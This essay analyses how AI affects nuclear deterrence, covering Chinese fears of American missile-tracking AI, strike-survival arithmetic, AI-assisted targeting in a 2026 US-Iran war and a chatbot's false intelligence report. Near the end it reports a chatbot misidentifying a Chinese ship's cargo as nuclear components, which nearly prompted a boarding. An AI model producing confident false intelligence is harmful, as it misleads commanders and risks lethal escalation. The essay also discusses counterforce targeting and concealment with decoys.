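Several measures protected the superpowers' missiles, but most had a drawback. Concrete silos forced an attacker to land its warheads closer. Putting several warheads on each missile let the few that survived an attack do more damage, but it also made each missile a better weapon for a first strike. Submarines could hide unless an enemy was following them. Long and Green note that during the 1960s the Soviet Union went from needing hours to launch its missiles to needing only minutes in a crisis. That made launch on warning possible. A country that can fire before the enemy's warheads land does not need its silos to survive, but it depends on its sensors being right, and in September 1983 Soviet sensors falsely reported an American missile launch.

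Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile defences because they threatened each side's ability to retaliate. Even a defence too weak to stop a full attack might stop the few missiles a country had left after a first strike. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 banned defences covering either whole country. It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each government could check compliance with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States shut its site in North Dakota in 1976 after a few months of operation.

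The treaty did not restrict warhead accuracy or the hunt for submarines. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but allowed more warheads on each missile, and both sides added them. When they began to negotiate reductions in the 1980s, each side defined stability to suit its own forces. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the resulting 1991 treaty adopted the American definition and helped shift the nuclear balance against the Soviet Union.

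## China's nuclear forces and the fear of American AI

Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster, according to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's strategy depends on enough of these missiles surviving a first strike to hit back. Chris Buckley, the chief China correspondent of *The New York Times*, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for an article published on 23 November 2026.

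The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear arsenals, estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800 and hold thousands more. China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. By January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into these silos and was finishing 30 more in its eastern mountains, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) figures reported in Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. In July 2026 China test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine.

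According to Buckley's review, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* describes this as a scenario, and nobody has reported an American system that can do it. The scenario does not require a machine to give the order. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, told *The Times* that no one is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch.

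As La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) points out, the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and it quotes no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers also have reasons to write about a threat besides believing in it, as the American services did when they estimated Soviet missiles. Still, the worry seems to extend beyond military researchers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that these risks weigh heavily in China's strategic thinking. According to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a report from the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網), he reasons that China has to assess whether the United States might, in an extreme case, combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken its ability to retaliate.

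### Other readings of the Chinese literature

In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) read a similar number of articles and found much less alarm. The articles appeared between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Most were about using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the series of steps from spotting a target to destroying it, or to improve supply and maintenance. The researchers found little on the risk of escalation, which Western writers on military AI discuss routinely.

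The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they drew on different sources. Buckley focused on nuclear weapons and included civilian scholars and at least one study from 2026, while Wang and colleagues covered PLA journal articles on AI in general. An officer can also worry about losing missiles without writing about escalation. Most likely, the fear is common among Chinese specialists in nuclear strategy and much less common among the engineers and staff officers who write most of the PLA's papers on AI.

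Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not reflect what the PLA actually does. They found concepts for using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate groups of machines, but no working applications. Chinese papers about American AI deserve at least as much caution, since their authors know less about American AI than about China's.

The PLA also wants many of the AI capabilities that its researchers fear from the United States. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found it pursuing AI for areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. American planners could see a threat in those requests, much as Chinese researchers do in American ones.

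Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI, summarises a 2018 argument by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. They argued that AI could upset the nuclear balance without being able to destroy every missile, because it only had to weaken the credibility of retaliation. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had already increased concern in China and Russia. They expected leaders to feel more pressure to strike first, or else to build more dangerous weapons and rush unsafe AI into service. They thought states would eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

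Their report also gave reasons for hope. Better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information where governments distrust each other and have to guess at intentions, and a country could strengthen its silos. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help inspectors verify arms agreements.

Saalman notes that these Chinese analyses draw on Western, and particularly American, writing. Some of their claims about American AI may therefore repeat American speculation, which would make them a poor guide to the technology. Fears that come from American writing can still influence policy as much as any others.

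### How AI could help, and what the defender can do

An attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear state has to find every weapon, track it until the attacking missile lands, and destroy it, all at nearly the same time. In *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*, the Bulgarian edition of a 2025 essay, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe how AI might help by pinpointing submarines and mobile launchers, disabling the networks that carry orders, and improving missile defence enough to stop whatever the victim still manages to fire.

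Tracking targets depends heavily on combining data from many sensors. A satellite photograph may show a large truck under some trees, while a radar satellite detects the same shape through cloud and a listening post picks up a short radio message nearby. Each clue means little alone, and human analysts could combine them for one valley but not for the whole of China every few minutes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that algorithms could merge such data fast enough to track targets in near real time.

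China can hide its mobile launchers among false targets. Suppose it has 100 launchers among 100,000 other large trucks, and a program recognises 95 per cent of the launchers while mistaking only 1 per cent of the other trucks for launchers. The program's list will contain 95 launchers and 1,000 harmless trucks. Hitting everything on it would take about 60 per cent of America's deployed warheads and would still miss five launchers. Checking the list with a different sensor would shorten it, but China could add to it again by using decoys that look and sound like launchers.

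AI can also help hide forces. Chen and Zhu suggested using adversarial networks, in which one AI learns to fool another. Burdette (2026) recommends in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* that the American military itself look for ways to use AI for deception.

A 90-second decision would matter most against mobile launchers. A president planning a first strike could take weeks to decide to attack, but speed would matter at the end, when a launcher has moved since the last report. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told *The Times* that China fears the United States could strike as soon as any weapon left its hiding place.

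How much a faster decision helps the attacker depends on how long the missile takes to arrive. If the attacker needs 30 minutes to decide and its missile needs another 30 to arrive, a launcher driving away at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Cutting the decision to 90 seconds reduces that area to about 1,400 square kilometres, still far too much for one warhead. If the missile arrives in six minutes, as Andropov believed the Pershing II would, the same cut reduces the area from about 1,800 square kilometres to about 80, which a handful of warheads might cover. Fast decisions are therefore much more dangerous when the attacker's weapons are stationed close to the target.

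Horowitz thinks drones could watch launchers continuously. If the attacker could also redirect weapons in flight, it would not have to guess where the launchers would be. But it would have to track and target every launcher in a very large country, against an enemy trying to hide them. Crews can keep launchers in tunnels or under bridges, stay off the radio, and choose routes at random. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that if a general decides by tossing a coin in private, even a very capable AI cannot predict the choice, because it lacks the necessary details of the toss.

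AI could help find submarines by picking faint sounds out of ocean noise, planning searches and linking sensors in the narrow waters submarines must pass through. The US Navy followed Soviet submarines for years with much cruder tools. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean has tried to collect ocean data and train AI to track better than people do. Horowitz doubts that this will make the oceans transparent. Underwater drones are small, have little power and cannot easily communicate. Even watching the chokepoints that Chinese submarines have to use would take a very large number of sensors, and better software can't detect sounds the sensors miss. China could also keep its submarines in guarded waters near home, as the Soviet Union did. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that it could even put them in Qinghai Lake, far inland.

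An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate by bombing command posts, jamming radios or breaking into computers. Fearon replies that a state can disconnect these systems from outside networks and put its codes on paper. He adds that such damage is usually temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before communications came back. Saalman cites research suggesting that orders for a nuclear campaign would probably go straight from China's Central Military Commission to the launch units, and that command posts may be underground, on trucks or in aircraft. A government could also let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital, but that would make an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely.

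Missile defence would come last, against any missiles that survived the first strike. AI could help it tell warheads from decoys and assign interceptors. The targeted state's countermeasures include more decoys, missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably and weapons that do not fly through space. The PLA Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help its missiles get past defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might even smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory.

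### The arithmetic of survival

If an attacker destroys each launcher with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it destroys all *n* launchers is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 320 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 4% |
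| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 73% |

An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of its targets would be an extraordinary military success, but it would almost certainly fail to disarm the victim. Against 100 launchers, raising the chance of destroying each one from 0.95 to 0.99 would destroy only four more on average, yet it would make destroying all of them about sixty times as likely.

Reaching 0.99 is hard because the attacker must find each launcher, track it until impact, and deliver a weapon that works. If those three steps are equally reliable, each has to succeed 99.7 per cent of the time. AI would mostly improve the first two. Firing two missiles at each launcher would guard against a faulty missile, but would not help if both went to the wrong place.

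Missile defence can make a disarming strike much more likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of about 100 launchers, every surviving launcher fires one missile, and the defences stop 80 per cent of those missiles. Each launcher then has a 1 per cent chance of landing a warhead (5 per cent × 20 per cent), and the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6 per cent without defences to 37 per cent with them. The superpowers limited such defences in 1972 for this reason.

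All of this assumes that each of the 100 launchers survives or is destroyed independently of the others, but the outcomes would probably be correlated. China's launchers may share a type of truck, a radio system and operating habits, so an enemy that learned to recognise one could recognise most of them. Correlation could also hurt the attacker, since a decoy that fools its AI once will probably fool it everywhere.

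Suppose that on half of all days American intelligence is good enough for an attack to destroy every launcher, while on the other half an attack would destroy each with probability 0.90. The average probability of destruction is still 0.95 per launcher, so five still survive on average. But the chance that none survives is now about 50 per cent. In the extreme case, where the launchers either all survive or are all destroyed, it is 95 per cent.

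The extreme case could convince Beijing that it is in mortal danger without giving Washington a good reason to attack. A Chinese planner would see a 95 per cent chance of losing every launcher. An American planner would see a 5 per cent chance that all 100 launchers survive and fire, and could not know in advance which outcome would occur.

Uncertainty about the chance of destroying each launcher has a similar effect. If Beijing thinks that chance is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.99, it should estimate the chance of losing all 100 launchers at about 19 per cent, roughly thirty times what it would be if 0.95 were certain. The best protection is to own weapons that fail for different reasons. If an enemy has an independent, even chance of a breakthrough against each of three kinds of force, it has one chance in eight of a breakthrough against all three.

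### Could a disarming strike work?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. They based this mainly on advances in weapon accuracy and remote sensing, and they wrote before the current generation of AI.

Fearon is much more doubtful, and he means his argument to hold even for AI far more capable than people. He argues that a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody can rehearse it. Air traffic operators can learn from millions of flights, but a first strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. An AI could run simulations, but its owners would have little way to tell whether its forecasts were any good, so he doesn't see how a government could get a trustworthy estimate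 of its chances.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the practical obstacles are severe, and expect rivals to respond with countermeasures, as they have since the start of the atomic age. They add that the American economy is nearly 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to make either country do what it wants, largely because both have nuclear weapons. Those weapons would also limit how much influence the United States could gain over them from AI-driven economic growth.

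Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) makes the strongest claim. According to Fearon, Geist uses theoretical computer science to argue that no computer, however good, could solve the sensor problems involved in a perfect first strike, and that the defender can make them as hard as it likes by adding decoys. This argument calls for some caution, because such results often concern the hardest version of a problem, and an attacker needs to solve only the one it faces. A real country may also have fewer decoys, or worse ones, than the theory allows.

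The two sides are partly answering different questions. If better sensors raise the chance of destroying each of 100 launchers from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of survivors falls from 20 to five. Lieber and Press would be right that the force had become far more vulnerable, and Fearon would also be right that the attacker still had less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. They disagree on whether any leader would risk retaliation from five surviving launchers, and on whether the defender could bring the number of survivors back up to 20 in time.

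Fearon is persuasive on the first point, since it is hard to think of a political aim worth losing several American cities. He may be too confident on the second. His conclusions apply to states that have positioned their forces well, and a state has to know it is vulnerable before it can fix the problem. For example, American submarines trailed Soviet ones for years. A government that learned of a similar weakness in the middle of a crisis would have no time to build decoys or dig tunnels. Some of the remedies are also alarming. Nuclear devices hidden near a rival's ports might restore deterrence, but their discovery could start a war.

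Fearon accepts that restoring a threatened deterrent can bring new dangers. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to shoot. In the same volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, much as Jervis argued about earlier weapons.

### Insecure states and risky uses of AI

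Horowitz hypothesizes that the less confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to use AI in ways that could make escalation happen at machine speed. AI may offer more speed and endurance but less reliability. A state that expects its missiles to survive can wait and check a warning, so it has little reason to accept that tradeoff. But a state that expects to lose them within half an hour may prefer a quick, doubtful warning to a reliable one that comes too late. It might let software judge whether an attack has begun, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines and aircraft.

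Detecting a nuclear attack is a particularly bad task to hand over to AI. An algorithm would have to train on simulations because there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest while a technology is new and people trust it more than they should. An officer in Petrov's position might then defer to the machine.

Horowitz says the evidence needed to test his hypothesis does not exist yet. He contrasts American officials, who sound unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks, with Russia, which has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo. This fits his theory, but Fearon links Poseidon to Russian worries about American missile defence, and those worries would have existed without AI. Horowitz also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that armed forces want their weapons to work and their leaders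 do not like to lose control of them.

China's position is hard to read. PLA writers worry that enemies could feed false data to their AI, that the AI could fabricate information, and that commanders could come to see only the options it shows them. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman observes that in a November 2025 white paper, China returned to a broader promise of human control over "relevant weapons systems", without singling out nuclear ones, but a change of wording in a diplomatic document is weak evidence.

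The PLA may have a separate reason to rely on AI. It has long complained of the "five incapables", meaning that many of its officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues think it may one day use advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. If it did, outsiders would see the kind of risky integration that Horowitz predicts, but fear for China's missiles might have little to do with it.

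If he is right, though, American attempts to track Chinese missiles could make the United States less safe even if they fail. They would give Beijing a reason to rely on faster but less reliable warning, and a false alarm could then lead China to launch missiles at the United States.

### What drives the Chinese build-up

China began expanding its nuclear forces before the current wave of AI. 聯合新聞網 reports that the expansion started about ten years ago and was meant to ensure that enough missiles would survive a first strike. So fear of a disarming strike may well have been there from the start, with AI later adding to older worries about accurate weapons and missile defences.

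The silos fit that older fear better than the newer one. An attacker can find concrete silos in a desert without AI, and a state worried mainly about AI-assisted searching would presumably spend its money on mobile launchers, tunnels, decoys and submarines. The 320 silos would instead force an attacker to hit a large number of hard targets. Aiming two warheads at each would take 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States deploys, before the attacker struck anything else. Empty silos could also serve as decoys, but this is less useful now that China has loaded hundreds of missiles into the silos.

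Silos are also more useful to a government that plans to launch on warning. Saalman reports that the November 2025 white paper listed strategic early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities China was building. Other research describes Chinese work on long-range radars and warning satellites. The white paper also repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Beijing could argue that launching on warning keeps that promise because the other side would already have fired, but that would be true only if the warning were correct.

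Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* says that AI, by speeding up American decisions, leaves Chinese leaders to choose between launching on warning and risking the whole arsenal. The article mixes the *Times* review with other sources, so it is hard to tell how many Chinese researchers argue this. Vulnerable silos and accurate enemy missiles are reason enough to adopt launch on warning even without AI, and the Soviet Union acquired the ability to launch within minutes in the 1960s.

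The pace of the build-up does not fit the AI explanation very well either. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the Pentagon's finding that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and that production had slowed, although the wider expansion continued. This slowdown came while AI was advancing quickly, but a shortage of material or factory capacity could explain it, so it counts only weakly against the AI explanation. Ambition probably plays a part as well, since Xi wants world-class armed forces by mid-century. The Rocket Force very likely has an interest in a larger budget too, but outsiders cannot check this because they lack records comparable to the Soviet and American ones.

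Fear of AI better explains some smaller choices, such as the Rocket Force's research into getting past defences, and perhaps what China does next. *The Times* suggests the fear could make Beijing less willing to limit an arsenal that is still much smaller than America's or Russia's. In the United States, General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, said in 2025 that China's build-up had outpaced every earlier American estimate. SIPRI reports that American advocates of nuclear weapons are pressing for a response to China's new deployments.

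## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officials soon credited AI with helping them choose targets. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war is closer to a test of AI against conventional forces and cannot show whether AI could help disarm a nuclear-armed country. The White House's *CNN Is Lying to Undermine Operation Epic Fury's Crushing Success* (2026) put destroying Iran's ballistic missiles and missile factories first among the campaign's aims, and those missiles were among Iran's main means of hitting back.

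### From sensor to strike

The main American targeting system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Klare (2026) describes what the system does now in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an article for the Arms Control Association. He draws partly on a talk that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave at a Palantir conference in March.

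The software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can ask it for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or communications centres, ranked by importance. For each target it suggests an attacking unit, a direction of approach and a weapon. A human officer should then review the target before a commander orders the strike. After the attack, the software processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. Stanley said that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this work and can now do it on one screen. Since late 2024 Maven has also included Anthropic's language model Claude, which helps to produce and rank the lists.

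Maven recommends targets, and a person has to decide before anyone fires. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without a further human decision. For example, a drone might circle over an area and dive on any radar that starts transmitting. If the drone misidentifies a target, it can kill at once, without the officer's approval that a Maven recommendation needs. According to a Council on Foreign Relations discussion held more than three months into the war, the United States used both AI tools like Maven and some of its new autonomous weapons in Iran.

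The difference shrinks if officers approve all of the software's recommendations. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust a machine's output, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

### What officials said and what the press added

The White House said on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, said in March that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds, which let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Neither statement shows how many of the 13,000 targets came from AI, or how many human analysts would have found without it.

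A more specific figure comes from a lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, over air pollution from the gas turbines that power a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. The Trump administration wanted the judge to dismiss the case. The Debrief (2026) quotes Stanley's sworn statement that Maven enabled American forces to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. He credited this efficiency to a government version of xAI's language model, Grok. Stanley made the official statement under oath, but he was also arguing that the Pentagon could not do without xAI.

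The Debrief went further and wrote that Grok had fired the missiles, which Stanley's statement does not support. He described software that helped people work faster and did not say that it chose the targets or launched anything.

Claude's part is also uncertain. The Jerusalem Post cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the American military used Claude to assist in the joint strikes with Israel. President Trump had told federal agencies in late February to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Both models may have run inside Maven, at different times or together. All these claims concern American software, so they do not show how Israel chose its own targets.

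Stanley's figures work out at about 21 targets an hour. If an officer spent half an hour checking each one, ten or eleven officers working around the clock could have reviewed them all, so the pace of the strikes allowed for careful review. The software may have listed targets too quickly for that. In an analysis for West Point's Lieber Institute, quoted by The Debrief, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett write that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour. Spending half an hour on each of those would have taken 500 officers. Central Command could have checked only the targets it meant to strike, but the official statements do not give the time anyone spent on each.

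On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Central Command's preliminary assessment blamed intelligence maps that did not show that the school, once part of a military base, had long been civilian. According to Klare, the school was also put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both accounts could be true, because the software could have repeated an error already in the maps.

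In AlterNet's *'Total embarrassment'*, a former defence official explains that years of analysis go into the target database, but that analysts might not review an entry again until someone considers striking it. An old mistake can therefore survive until then. The decision to strike becomes the last chance to notice that a base has become a school, and speeding up that decision leaves less time to check.

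### What speed does to the value of surprise

To see how faster targeting could encourage a first strike, suppose a country keeps 100 missile launchers at sites its enemy knows. When the crews learn of an attack, they start driving the launchers away, and half of the remaining launchers leave every two hours. Assume, in the attacker's favor, that each strike destroys one launcher that has not yet left.

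| Launchers the attacker can destroy per hour | Destroyed in a surprise attack | Destroyed if the crews have two hours' warning | Launchers saved by the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| 20 | 58 | 36 | 22 |
| 100 | 86 | 46 | 40 |

The faster attacker destroys more launchers, but it also has much more to lose by giving warning. A government that issues an ultimatum, or allows one more day of talks, may give the other side time to hide its forces. In this example, two hours' notice reduces the number of launchers destroyed by eight for a slow attacker and by 40 for a fast one.

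If the defender's crews wait for orders, 70 launchers will survive the slow attacker but only 14 will survive the fast one. A government facing the fast attacker therefore has reason to scatter its launchers at the first sign of trouble or to fire the missiles before losing them. Scattering them is safer, but an enemy watching the launchers leave might think they are preparing to fire, and would also see its best chance to destroy them disappearing.

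Destroying air defences adds to the effect. If the attacker destroys radars and anti-aircraft missiles in the first hours, later waves of aircraft can fly closer to their targets and use cheaper bombs, with fewer losses.

In the simple model of surprise attack, a state did better to strike if it put the chance of being attacked above 20 per cent. Suppose one state acquires faster targeting, which halves its loss from striking first, from 10 to 5. Its threshold falls to 5/45, or about 11 per cent. Its rival would now lose 120 instead of 100 if struck first, so the rival's threshold also falls, to 10/70, or about 14 per cent. Each state is now more dangerous to the other, even though only one has the new system.

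### What still limits the attacker

If Central Command really could generate 1,000 targets an hour, it could have listed all 13,000 in 13 hours, but its forces took 38 days to strike them. Even allowing for duplicates and for targets that appeared only later, the speed of listing targets evidently did not limit the pace of the campaign, and faster listing would not have made cruise missiles fly faster or let aircraft carry more bombs.

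The supply of munitions limits how long an attacker can sustain its strikes. Stanley's 96 hours averaged about 500 munitions a day. At that rate a stock of 10,000 would last 20 days, and the attacker would also have to consider how many it would have left for another war. The other 34 days of the White House count averaged about 325 targets a day. The slower pace may reflect a shortage of munitions, tired crews or a lack of targets worth hitting, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

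The attacker also has to find out which targets it has destroyed. Stanley's figures imply about one munition per target. If nine in ten munitions worked, 200 of the 2,000 targets would survive. Commanders would not know which, so hitting all the survivors again would take another 2,000 munitions instead of 200. Software can process damage reports quickly, but it cannot detect a launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance.

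American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Intelligence agencies rated their first assessment of the damage "low-confidence" and based it only on satellite images and intercepted communications, according to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that was attacking CNN's coverage of the assessment. The outlet also cites an Axios report that Israeli intercepts suggested Iranian military officials were giving false accounts of the situation. If so, anyone intercepting their communications would have collected false information, which faster software would only have processed sooner.

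Dispersal and decoys limit conventional strikes for the same reasons they protect China's missiles. An attacker that bombs a decoy may also record the strike as a success.

About six weeks into a ceasefire, CNN reported that, according to American intelligence, Iran was rebuilding its forces faster than expected and might restore its drone programme in as little as six months. AlterNet's *Intel community debunks Trump commander's sworn testimony on Iran* contrasts this with Cooper's more favourable account. If the intelligence is right, the American advantage is reversible, and Washington might have to choose between bombing again and accepting the loss of its gains.

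These limits matter more over a long war than in its first hours. An attacker with full magazines and a good target list could do great damage before dispersal or repairs made much difference. Even in those first hours, AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Analysts had studied many of the fixed sites for years and did not need to find them quickly. Speed would have helped most against targets that moved or that planners had missed. The official totals are counts of targets struck, so they do not show what share of Iran's launchers the first attacks destroyed, let alone what that share would have been without AI.

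For first-strike incentives, what other governments believe about the war may matter more than the missing number.

### What Beijing and Washington concluded

Chen Yixin heads China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 the official magazine *China Cyberspace* posted an article containing his warning about AI. According to an Agence France-Presse report in the Egyptian newspaper *Shorouk*, he wrote that the war between the United States and Iran had shown that AI plays a pivotal role in military conflict and that the more technologically advanced side now has the battlefield advantage. He called AI the main arena of global technological competition. He argued that China must become self-reliant in the key technologies, including the advanced chips used to train AI models.

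The war is weak evidence for Chen's claim about the battlefield. The United States had far more aircraft, satellites and money than Iran, and would have had a huge advantage even without AI. But Chen did not need to separate the effect of AI from these other advantages, because if Chinese leaders believe that the side with better AI wins, they will want better AI, whatever contributed most to the American strikes.

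Chen's article was mostly about dangers other than war. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) emphasises his fears about political control, foreign spying and hostile propaganda. He also complained that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology and monopolise standards. A security minister has institutional reasons to stress such threats, and his article does not prove that fear of an American attack drives China's AI policy. Still, he did not propose that China slow down because of AI's dangers. Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese documents, notes in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that Beijing plans to advance on every front in AI despite these concerns.

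The Chinese company MizarVision claims that it quickly located American weapons deployed in the Middle East before the fighting and "exposed" how carrier groups refuelled, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It also claims to track American medium-range missiles in Asia in real time. The company has a commercial interest in exaggerating, and it does not disclose where it gets its satellite images or its data on aircraft and ships. But if its claims are even partly true, a country would find it harder to hide preparations for a surprise attack. In the table, that moves the attacker from the surprise column towards the warning column. Such tracking could also give the defender a reason to act on every American exercise that resembles a build-up.

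In January 2026, the month before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy. The memo announcing it, quoted in Hindustan Times, ordered the department to give its three million military and civilian personnel access to leading American AI models at every level of classification. Hegseth promised to remove bureaucratic barriers and encourage experiments. The strategy included projects for managing battles, analysing intelligence and supporting decisions. More than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months, according to a Pentagon count reported in TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*.

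Fear of falling behind was part of the reason the US military adopted AI. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports concern that China and other rivals could overtake the United States in using the technology. Hegseth spoke of ensuring that America would lead. A government would write much the same strategy whether it feared coming second or wanted to dominate, so a Chinese official reading the US strategy could not be sure which motive lay behind it. Companies were also eager to sell. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several AI firms with Pentagon agreements and describes such contracts as lucrative.

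The strategy carries a risk even before any rival responds, because when an organisation rushes a new tool to three million people, some of them will use it badly. American officials told CNN that parts of the government used different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for checking the results. A mistake involving a Chinese ship happened under these conditions.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

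CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that spring, during the war (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). Dozens of outlets repeated the story. An intelligence report had warned that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, an alarming claim in a war meant partly to keep Iran from getting the bomb.

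The Hawaii headquarters of American special operations forces in the Pacific provided intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts of communications and other electronic signals, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

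The report looked like any other, and according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated it as accurate and prepared to intercept the vessel. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that the analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information. None of these accounts explains what prompted the closer look. It could have been a routine check working as intended, or one officer's doubts. The Maritime Executive adds that the ship continued its voyage.

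The whole story depends on anonymous sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, two said that personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were airborne. Later reports add little corroboration, since they mostly repeat CNN. They also disagree about whether the same person called the intelligence "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

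The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an Agence France-Presse version of the story, reports that Central Command did not immediately respond either. Their lack of response proves little, and sources worried about the rush to adopt AI would have a motive to tell the story in its most frightening form. Still, four people described an operation that had reached the point of preparing to intercept a ship, which is reasonably good evidence that something like it happened. Their judgement of how close it came to war is much less certain.

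CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. That distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". It is also unclear where the ship was going, whether the analyst doubted the answer, and what checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation. Without the original question and answer, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot invented the cargo, misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest or drew a poor conclusion from poor intelligence.

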